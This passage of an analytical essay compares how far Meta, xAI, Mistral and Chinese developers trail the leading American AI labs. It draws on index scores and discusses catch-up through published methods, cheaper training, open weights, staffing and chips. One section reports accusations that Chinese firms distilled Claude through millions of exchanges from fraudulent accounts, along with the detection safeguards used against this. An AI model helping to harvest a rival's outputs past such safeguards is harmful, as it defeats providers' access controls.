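Meta's lag behind the frontier varied the most. Llama 3.1 was a little over two months behind in July 2024. Its successor, Llama 4 Maverick, came out in April 2025 and scored 133 when the record was almost 145, which put it nine and a half months behind. Meta then went a year without a better model in Epoch's table, and its lag grew to over 21 months. Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, was between four and five months behind. That single release cut Meta's lag by well over a year, which is perhaps the best evidence in the data that a rich developer can fall far behind and still get close to the frontier again.

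Elon Musk's xAI, by contrast, fell further behind. Grok 4 was only a month behind the record-holder in July 2025, which made xAI as close to the lead as any developer except OpenAI. Grok 4.20 was three months behind in February 2026, and Grok 4.5 was seven and a half months behind in July 2026. Each model was better than xAI's previous main model, but OpenAI and Anthropic were improving faster.

Mistral fell further behind the leading developers after reasoning models arrived, and it isn't near parity with them on this measure. Mistral Large 2 was three and a half months behind in July 2024. Mistral Medium 3.5, in April 2026, scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, a lag of 16 months.

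Google went a shorter time without a model close to the record, from February to September 2026. In early September its newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157, about the level OpenAI had reached in February. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 a few weeks later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the leading models of late October at 169 (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra), 168 (GPT-6.1 Sol), and 166 (Argon and Claude Fable 5.1).

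The leading group's membership has changed much more than its size. Two to four American companies have been within a few months of each other at almost any time since early 2024, but only OpenAI and Anthropic have been among them for most of that period.

### China's lag, 2023 to mid-2026

The figures showing the fastest Chinese progress come from Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index. At the end of 2023, the best American model beat the best Chinese one by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The lead was 24.3 points on MATH, which uses competition math problems, and 31.6 points on HumanEval, which uses short programming tasks. A year later, the gaps were 0.3, 1.6 and 3.7 points.

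The American lead didn't collapse in the same way on the ECI. It was nine points at the end of 2023 and nearly ten at the end of 2024, because the best models of both countries had improved by about 16 points. By late 2024 strong models scored close to full marks on all three of the AI Index's tests, which left little room for an advantage like o1's to show.

The lag in months shrank in 2024. No Chinese model caught up with GPT-4 until May, 14 months after its release, which Epoch AI gives as the longest lag on record. By December, DeepSeek-V3 was only six months behind. But much of this reduction came from faster American progress. The frontier had hardly moved between March 2023 and the following spring, so a nine-point gap represented more than a year. Once the frontier was moving quickly, OpenAI covered the same nine points in only months.

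The main Chinese releases after that were as follows. The last column gives the lag on the day of release.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Newest American record-holder it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 |
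| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | GPT-5 Pro | 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 |

R1 deserves its fame, because for the five weeks until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was the best model from any developer except OpenAI. The newsletter Interconnects attributes this to DeepSeek moving to reasoning models extremely quickly, faster than many American companies. DeepSeek lost its lead over those companies once they had reasoning models of their own. Moonshot's first Kimi K2, released in July 2025, is missing from the table because it scored below an updated R1 that DeepSeek had released in May.

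A developer's lag grows by a month for every month it goes without releasing a better model, so the average over time is higher than most of the figures for release days. Epoch AI put the average lag from 2023 to the end of 2025 at seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. The lag shows no clear downward trend after 2024. China's lag was shorter in mid-2025 than in the following spring.

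The lag in the table also depends on which Chinese company one looks at. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag of eight and a half months is close to CAISI's estimate of about eight, but V4 wasn't the best Chinese model at the time. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, with a score of 151 and a lag of just over six months. The rule is also sensitive to tiny differences in score. If GLM-5.2 had scored 0.04 points higher, it would have matched Gemini 3 Pro and its lag would have been seven months instead of eight.

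Epoch AI tracks open-weight models separately, and finds shorter lags for them than for Chinese models. The average was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and Epoch AI found a lag of four months for January to May 2026. The open-weight lags are shorter, even though the best open-weight models were Chinese by 2026, for two reasons. Llama 3.1, an American model, kept the open-weight lag short in 2024, and Epoch AI uses a more generous definition of catching up for open-weight models. It refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the refits. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the four-month lag becomes six months. The six-month figure is more comparable with the Chinese lags, and using it makes the two series roughly agree.

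### Kimi K3 and the "record-low" gap

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes it as the first open model of around three trillion parameters. Much of the press treated it as the moment China caught up with the United States, as in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that K3 could narrow the gap within weeks. Interconnects more cautiously thought the gap had shrunk from between six and nine months to perhaps three to five.

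The ECI supports the careful version. K3's final score of 157.3 is almost two points higher than the preliminary estimate that scaling01 used, but it still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag is the same 4.4 to 5.3 months. Measured in points, the American lead fell from almost eleven in late April to five in July. K3 also scored higher than anything Google, Meta or xAI had released at the time, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max did the same in August. For about two months, two Chinese companies were closer to the frontier than every American company except OpenAI and Anthropic.

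K3 came close to the leading models on some kinds of work and was far behind on others. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) tested it on office tasks that involve thousands of input files and end in a spreadsheet or presentation. K3 ranked second, 31 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which means it would lose about 54 percent of direct comparisons with that model. The Decoder reports that K3 scored about 39 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, while some American models scored close to 90.

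Another widely repeated figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Chinese models were 6 percent behind American ones on leading benchmarks in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The fall is informative if Bloomberg measured the same thing each month. The 6 percent figure is much harder to interpret because it doesn't show how long China would need to catch up. It also seems to largely reflect progress in programming. TNW traces the June improvement to GLM-5.2, which had reached the top of a ranking for coding agents. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 was not the best Chinese model, and the gap in June was nearly nine points, slightly more than at the end of 2025. The ECI gap narrowed in July, with K3.

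### The gap widens again

American developers soon released the models they had been working on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out eight days after K3, and by late October five American models scored between 166 and 169. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a score of 174, five points above the previous record and above the trend for reasoning models, though they note that this is only one data point. Five points is about four months of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points a year, or about two months at the pace of the five months between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

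Chinese developers kept improving too. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, briefly appeared to have caught up with some of the newer American models. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests, and K3.1 Pro scored 12 points below the leader on the new version.

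By 8 December that gap had grown to 18 points. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, compares this with a gap of four points in January. That comparison exaggerates the change, because the January tests were different and easier for Chinese models. The growth from 12 to 18 points is better evidence of a widening gap, since both figures come from the same version of the index, within six weeks of each other. Over that period the best American score rose seven points, to Fable 5.2's 65, and the best Chinese score rose one point, to 47 for MiniMax-M4, the newest model from the Shanghai developer MiniMax.

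The gap is less clear when measured in months. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro needed only 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model, according to a separate index. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months and attributes it to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Mantell and Stewart found that, on the hacking-only version of the ECI, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months and 11 points behind the leaders in October.

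A lag of 93 days and a gap of 12 to 18 points can both be right, because the lag is measured back to when American models were at the same level. If K3.1 Pro matched the American models of July, the lag leaves out the gains those companies had made by late October, which were more than six ECI points, or almost half a year's progress at the usual rate. The 93-day figure also applied only when K3.1 Pro came out. By early December the lag had grown to four and a half months, unless MiniMax-M4 is a much bigger improvement than its one extra point suggests.

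The reports of a record low and the reports of a widening gap are mostly about different months. The gap narrowed in mid-2026, more on programming and office work than on mathematics, and widened again in the autumn. A reasonable estimate of the Chinese lag in December is five to nine months, which is close to the average since 2023. The excitement of July and the gloom of November are both poor guides to the longer record. Huxiu itself cautions that one ranking is far from the whole picture of Chinese AI.

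Anthropic led the American developers on both indexes after Fable 5.2. Its five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra may not have lasted long, because OpenAI's best public model by December was the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Huxiu reported that the top ten models on the Intelligence Index all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI and Meta are therefore better described as part of the chasing group, along with the best Chinese developers.

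### Models that the public can't use

All these rankings compare models that developers have released or let outsiders test. A company's best model is often an unreleased one that its own staff have been using for weeks or months. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones probably understates the true gap, because leading closed labs sometimes hold models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

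Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a hidden lead. Employees had access from 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's report on the model, which scaling01 cites. When Anthropic announced it on 7 April, only participants in Project Glasswing could use it. The February version may have differed from the one in the system card, but if it was about as good, the lead was substantial. Mythos Preview scores 161 by scaling01's estimate, while the best public model on 24 February scored 156 and Anthropic's best public model scored 155. OpenAI sold nothing as good until GPT-5.5 Pro, eight weeks after Anthropic's employees got access, and Anthropic's ordinary customers waited 15 weeks for Claude Fable 5.

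This changes the comparison with China more than the public record suggests. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at under two months without counting Mythos, because Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored slightly higher on the Intelligence Index than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A reply objected that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 at most a couple of weeks before release, and put the true gap at about six months. That estimate now looks too low, since K3 was still about four points short when it came out, almost five months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. If Moonshot and Z.ai reach that level in late December, as scaling01 projected, they will be ten months behind Anthropic.

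The effect on the backward-looking gap is smaller. K3 matched GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released 5.3 months earlier. If OpenAI's staff had used Codex for six weeks before its release, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, and Moonshot had K3 for two weeks before launching it, the lag was a little over six months. scaling01 makes a similar correction, suggesting that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month. Neither estimate rests on much evidence about how long Chinese developers wait before releasing a model.

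Mythos Preview was probably not an isolated case. In July 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and scaling01 presumed that GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 had already finished training. The companies, in scaling01's view, were holding models back because the law on releasing them was uncertain. That worry had some basis, since the Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) notes that the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn about a month before K3's launch. When a government takes a model off the market, the lead that customers can see narrows, but the developer's researchers may still have full use of the model.

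Google's known delays are shorter. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. But Epoch AI lists AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, as unreleased.

Unreleased models could make the real gap between the American companies larger or smaller than the public one. In February, Mythos Preview was still internal and led every public model by about five points, the size of Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra in November. The public rankings in February put OpenAI first, which was wrong unless OpenAI also had an unreleased model that was just as good.

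## What lets followers catch up

The causes of near-parity matter as much as its size, because a similarity that comes from lucky release dates could vanish within a year. Cloutier and colleagues describe the competition between closed and open-weight models as a cycle. A leading company makes a discovery and trains a much better model, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. Over three eras (early scaling, reasoning models and agents), the time open models took to match the closed model that began each era fell by about half from one era to the next. Three eras give only two comparisons, which is weak evidence of a trend. Still, followers caught up in all three eras, and they had several ways of doing it.

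### Published methods, and knowing that something works

OpenAI revealed almost nothing about how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, and hid the model's full reasoning from users. But rivals could see that a model that worked through problems at length did much better at mathematics and programming, so they knew where to focus their effort. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran once someone had shown it was possible.

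DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI's first o1 models, and published its method along with the weights. The method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts the same problem several times, the program marks each final answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more probable. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

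advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. Developers don't need written worked solutions or the second neural network that earlier methods used to predict how well the model would do.

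The recipe also took fairly little computation. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and they speculate that o1 took ten times as many. Several other developers had reasoning models within months. Ho's other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

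DeepSeek may have built R1 using some of OpenAI's output as well as the knowledge that reasoning models work. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek extracted o1's hidden reasoning and trained on it. What other companies learned from R1 is less disputed, because DeepSeek published its method.

Ho doubts that copying does much to close the gap. A published method narrows it only if the method helps followers more than leaders, and leaders read the same papers. If DeepSeek finds a trick that halves the cost of training and OpenAI adopts it too, a company with a tenth of OpenAI's resources still has only a tenth of those resources. Copying also takes time, because even a follower that learned the whole method on release day would have to find out which details matter and then spend perhaps three months on a new training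 run. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could simply copy.

These are good reasons to think that copying won't remove the leader's advantage in resources, but weaker reasons to expect a long lag. A follower that is always one training run and a few months of experiments behind is still near parity. Leaders can slow copying by publishing less, but o1 suggests that this has limited effect. The details of its method stayed secret, yet rivals got most of the way to matching it because the product was on sale.

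### Cheaper training for the same ability

Better algorithms and better data keep reducing the *compute*, or amount of computation, that it takes to train a model of a given ability. Suppose this amount falls by a factor of g every year. If the leader's model took C operations to train, the same ability takes C/g^t after t years. A follower that can afford only C/k catches up with today's leader when g^t = k, which is after

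t = ln k / ln g

years. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is that g is about 10 when one counts all stages of training. That is Ho's own view and not an official figure from Epoch AI. With k = 10, the follower needs ln 10 / ln 10, or exactly one year. But Ho's 80 percent range for g runs from 2 to 50, which means anything from seven months to more than three years.

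Other estimates are just as far apart. An earlier study by Ho and others found that g was about 3, counting only the first and largest stage of training. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that it was about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach given levels of ability on the Intelligence Index. A weighted average across levels gives 60, but the median is only 16. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so all these numbers depend on guesses about a small set of models.

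The formula assumes the follower's compute stays the same, but it usually doesn't. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the follower's compute grows by a factor of c each year, the catch-up time becomes ln k / ln(gc). The table gives the time with and without this growth for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

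| Estimate of g | Where it comes from | Months to catch up, fixed compute | Months, compute growing 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Ho's range | 40 | 12 |
| 3 | Ho and others, 2024 | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | Amodei, 2025 | 20 | 9 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 12 | 7 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 | 6 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 | 5 |

The last column shows how a developer can stay close to the leader with permanently less compute. If both sides' compute grows fivefold a year and g is 10, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute stays seven months behind. The average Chinese lag since 2023 is also seven months. The match is partly luck, because nobody knows k or g very well, but it suggests that a follower can stay within months of the leader with far less compute.

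The formula also assumes that the follower gets better methods and data as soon as they exist. If the leader makes training ten times cheaper and tells nobody how, the follower's costs don't fall. The drop in training compute therefore helps followers only if methods and data spread, and leaders could slow that spread by keeping both to themselves.

Some improvements may also be worth less to a follower because they work best at large scale. Ho cites an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older kind of network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continued, the advantage would be more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations, though that is far beyond any run in the experiment. Going by the two measured values, a training run a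 tenth the size gets a gain about 2.6 times smaller. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. A follower with less compute has to wait longer for the benefits of such methods than the formula implies.

Ho thinks better data explains much of the rest of the fall in training compute, and some of that data comes from other models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the language model BERT's ability with 3 percent of the training compute because it was trained on BERT's outputs. So g already includes some of the benefit of distillation, and adding the two together would count that benefit twice.

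### Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities. People now use the term for a simpler method, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Interconnects points out that every serious developer trains on model-written data, and companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

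In February, Anthropic made the first detailed accusations of 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, they mainly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, and went through resellers because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Later disclosures named more developers and gave much larger numbers. The June figure below comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, and the September figures come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

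| Developer | February disclosure | June disclosure | September disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

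Alibaba's two periods overlap, so their figures can't be added together to get a total. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day.

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model on general sale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named six developers and called distillation the core of their strategy. It said the Chinese government probably knew about this.

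China's government says the country's AI sector made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026), and its commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, mocked Kratsios's accusation by writing that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by building a frontier model in 15 days, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to the lack of public evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

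Xia's dates are questionable, because Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3. That is still too short to build a model of K3's size from nothing, but it could be enough to add Fable's answers to the last stage of training, when developers teach a nearly finished model to reason and carry out tasks. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The timing is therefore evidence against Moonshot having copied K3 wholesale from Fable, but not against Fable having made a smaller contribution.

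The agencies' advisory has a worse problem with dates. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek did release. That wouldn't explain why the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after the stated period. Some of the distillation probably happened, given how many companies report seeing it, but the advisory isn't reliable enough to show how much R1 depended on American models.

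Anthropic's counts are also a poor measure of how much anyone learned. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Anthropic itself says the resellers mix distillation with unrelated requests. The agencies say that MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code for ordinary programming work, which breaks Anthropic's rules but transfers ability only in the way any good tool does.

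#### How much ability it transfers

DeepSeek ran the clearest experiment, training several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. According to Epoch AI, this kind of training can take as few as four billion tokens, which is very little for a language model. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9 percent. On GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, the same three models scored 71.5, 62.1 and 33.8 percent. A model trained on a stronger model's outputs can therefore get close to it on narrow tests if it isn't too small, but it falls further behind on questions that require knowledge.

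Distillation seems to save less compute when measured across many abilities at once. The American open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, and distillation was only part of its developers' method. Ho tentatively concludes that a follower can cut its compute severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

Suppose distillation triples what a follower gets from its compute, reducing a tenfold disadvantage to 3.3-fold. With compute growing fivefold a year and g at 10, the lag falls from about seven months to a little under four. The true saving is probably smaller, since g already includes some distillation. If these assumptions are about right, distillation explains a good part of China's closeness to the frontier, but China would be within a year of it even without distillation.

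Interconnects is more skeptical about the benefit. It judges DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, the only ones that Anthropic had disclosed by February, too few to matter. Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges might total between 150 and 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but Interconnects doesn't think distillation was crucial for them either. Training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and researchers don't fully understand why. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and training on a rival's attempts can't replace that. Alibaba's later traffic was about nine times the February total, though, so this judgment may not hold for Qwen.

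Tests of K3 by the British and American AI institutes offer indirect evidence that it learned from Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32 percent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser, while the leading American models scored 76 percent with their safeguards off. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 in none. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's public answers would contain little of this skill, and a model that had learned mostly from them would have this kind of gap.

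But K3 was also far behind on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and Anthropic doesn't block mathematics. A simpler explanation for both results is that K3 trails on the hardest problems of every kind. The hacking results fit the accusation, but they would probably look much the same if Moonshot had never used Claude.

The growth in Chinese scores is similarly ambiguous. scaling01 found that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since autumn 2025, despite having less compute and weaker models to help them, but the comparison included only the two fastest-improving Chinese companies. Distillation is one possible reason for the faster growth, and another is that following is easier than leading. SCSP, which wants tougher action against distillation, grants that benchmark scores can't distinguish its effects from those of Chinese developers' own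 engineering.

#### Whether leaders can stop it

Companies can hide their models' reasoning, as Google did with Gemini, and look for accounts with suspicious usage. Anthropic reported in October that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent. The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspicious users get. Interconnects doubts that leaders can ever fully prevent distillation while they sell access to their best models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to prevent than direct collection.

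The autumn of 2026 provides early but weak evidence of how much the safeguards matter. The American lead on the Intelligence Index grew, as one would expect if distillation had been important and Anthropic had cut it off. But the Chinese models released then probably got much of their training before the safeguards took effect, and American developers had a strong run of releases. Chinese models released in the first half of 2027 will be much better evidence.

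### Open weights as a starting point

When a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can download the finished model in hours, adapt it and build on it without paying for the original training. DeepSeek, for example, experimented with Qwen after Alibaba had done most of the work. After Z.ai released GLM-5, other people quickly compressed it into a version that could run locally without an internet connection, according to Fast Company Middle East.

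In 2026, any company that could afford to run the best open-weight model could be about four months behind the frontier without training a model of its own. Open weights increase the number of companies and countries near the frontier, but they do little to bring the best follower closer to the leader. The leading American companies don't publish their best models' weights, so followers mostly gain capabilities from other followers' open models.

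Popularity is weaker evidence that this matters. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among hundreds of models. Low prices explain much of that. Epoch AI also notes that most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. The ranking still shows that many customers are happy with models below the frontier, and their spending may help pay for the next Chinese models.

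Followers can also change their minds about whether to release open models. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in July 2024 arguing that open models were the way forward, but by the spring of 2026 Meta was planning to release its next generation closed, with open versions "eventually". Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Baidu, however, dropped its commitment to closed models after R1 came out, citing DeepSeek as a reason. If the best Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, they would lose little, but dozens of smaller companies would fall behind.

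### Staff who change employers

Researchers who move to a rival bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed and which details of a training run matter. They can share it as soon as they start work, although their new employer still has to train a model. Laws and contracts protect specific secrets, but they can't easily stop a researcher from avoiding an approach they know failed.

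Meta may be the best example of a follower catching up. In the summer of 2025, when its models were well behind, it hired heavily from rivals for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In April 2026, its Muse Spark model brought it back to within months of the frontier. The day before the release, Ho had written that the effects of the hiring remained to be seen. Meta's enormous amount of compute also helped, but it had plenty when it released Llama 4 too.

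Researchers who change jobs can help leaders as well as followers. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, but others leave poorer companies and universities for higher pay at richer ones. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho estimates that the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

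This channel therefore does more to keep American companies level with one another than to keep China level with the United States. But China has plenty of researchers of its own. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's largest, 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. DeepSeek and Moonshot probably don't lack people who can understand a new method.

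### Chips, data centers and investors

American developers buy much of their computing capacity from the same few suppliers. Nvidia sells each new generation of chips to every customer that can pay, and Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, but a developer that needs capacity sooner can rent it.

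Some AI developers get computing power and funding from their rivals. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, whose models were well behind the frontier in 2026. Anthropic, one of the leaders, has agreed to a compute deal with SpaceX that it expects will substantially increase its capacity. Google competes with Anthropic but is also one of its main investors and chip suppliers. An investor with stakes in more than one developer has a reason to keep several of them in business.

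These ties keep a rich follower from falling behind because it lacks hardware, but they can also help a leader extend its lead, as the SpaceX deal does. They would weaken if suppliers reserved their capacity for themselves or for a single customer, and they last only as long as investors are willing to fund companies that are behind.

#### China's shortage of compute

Chinese developers have less access to this market. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. But MiniMax and Z.ai are two of China's smaller developers, and Alibaba or ByteDance can spend far more, so a single figure for the two countries would be misleading. Ho guesses that the overall gap hadn't changed much by early 2026.

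The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Developers there can rent capacity abroad, smuggle chips or use Chinese ones. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the export controls cover. Large-scale smuggling is difficult, though. According to Interconnects, it's far easier for a Chinese company to get around a ban on using an American model than to smuggle in and set up tens of thousands of chips, and distillation is partly another way to get compute.

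Meituan's LongCat 2.0, the model trained without Nvidia hardware, reached the top three on OpenRouter by the end of June 2026, within weeks of its release, according to Gul. A Chinese company can therefore train a popular model without American chips, though Chinese chips may not be good or plentiful enough to train a model at the frontier. Ho expects the controls and the difficulty of expanding domestic production to keep the gap from narrowing much for the next two or three years. Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

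The catch-up formula gives a lag of seven months for a tenfold compute gap, ten months for a thirtyfold gap and 14 months for a hundredfold gap, if g is 10 and compute grows fivefold a year on both sides. Export controls that cut Chinese compute to a third of what it would have been therefore add only a little over three months to the lag. They would have a larger effect if they slowed the growth of Chinese compute year after year. If American compute grew fivefold a year and Chinese compute 2.5-fold, the backward-looking lag would lengthen by about two months every year.

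### What depends on the leaders releasing their models

Distillation depends most directly on releases, because a developer can't train on the answers of a model it can't use. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, it cut off most of this supply for about two months, until Fable 5 came out. Knowing that an approach is worth pursuing depends only partly on releases, because rivals could also learn this from an announcement with convincing test results. A leader could hide even this by staying silent.

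The fall in training compute depends on leaders releasing their models to the extent that followers get their methods and data by studying or distilling those models. Open weights come from developers other than the leaders, although open models would probably be worse if their developers had no frontier model to learn from. Staff and shared suppliers help followers whether or not the leaders release anything. An employee who leaves Anthropic knows about models that the public has never seen, and a follower would benefit just as much from Nvidia's next chip if its rivals kept their models secret.

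If the leaders stopped releasing their best models, American followers would keep their best ways of catching up, while Chinese developers would lose much of what they now get from the frontier. Parity among American companies therefore has more durable causes than near-parity between the United States and China. Leaders have a strong reason to keep releasing their best models, since selling access to models pays for much of their compute. Interconnects doesn't expect any leading company to stop selling access soon, but a company could sell its second-best model and keep the best for its own researchers.

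## Whether the leading models are interchangeable

Two models can have the same overall score and still be good at different things. If Anthropic's models were best at chip design and Google's at biology, the two companies would be near parity and would also have something to trade. The argument from specialization would then add to the case for several AI powers. So it matters whether the leading models have different strengths and whether those differences last.

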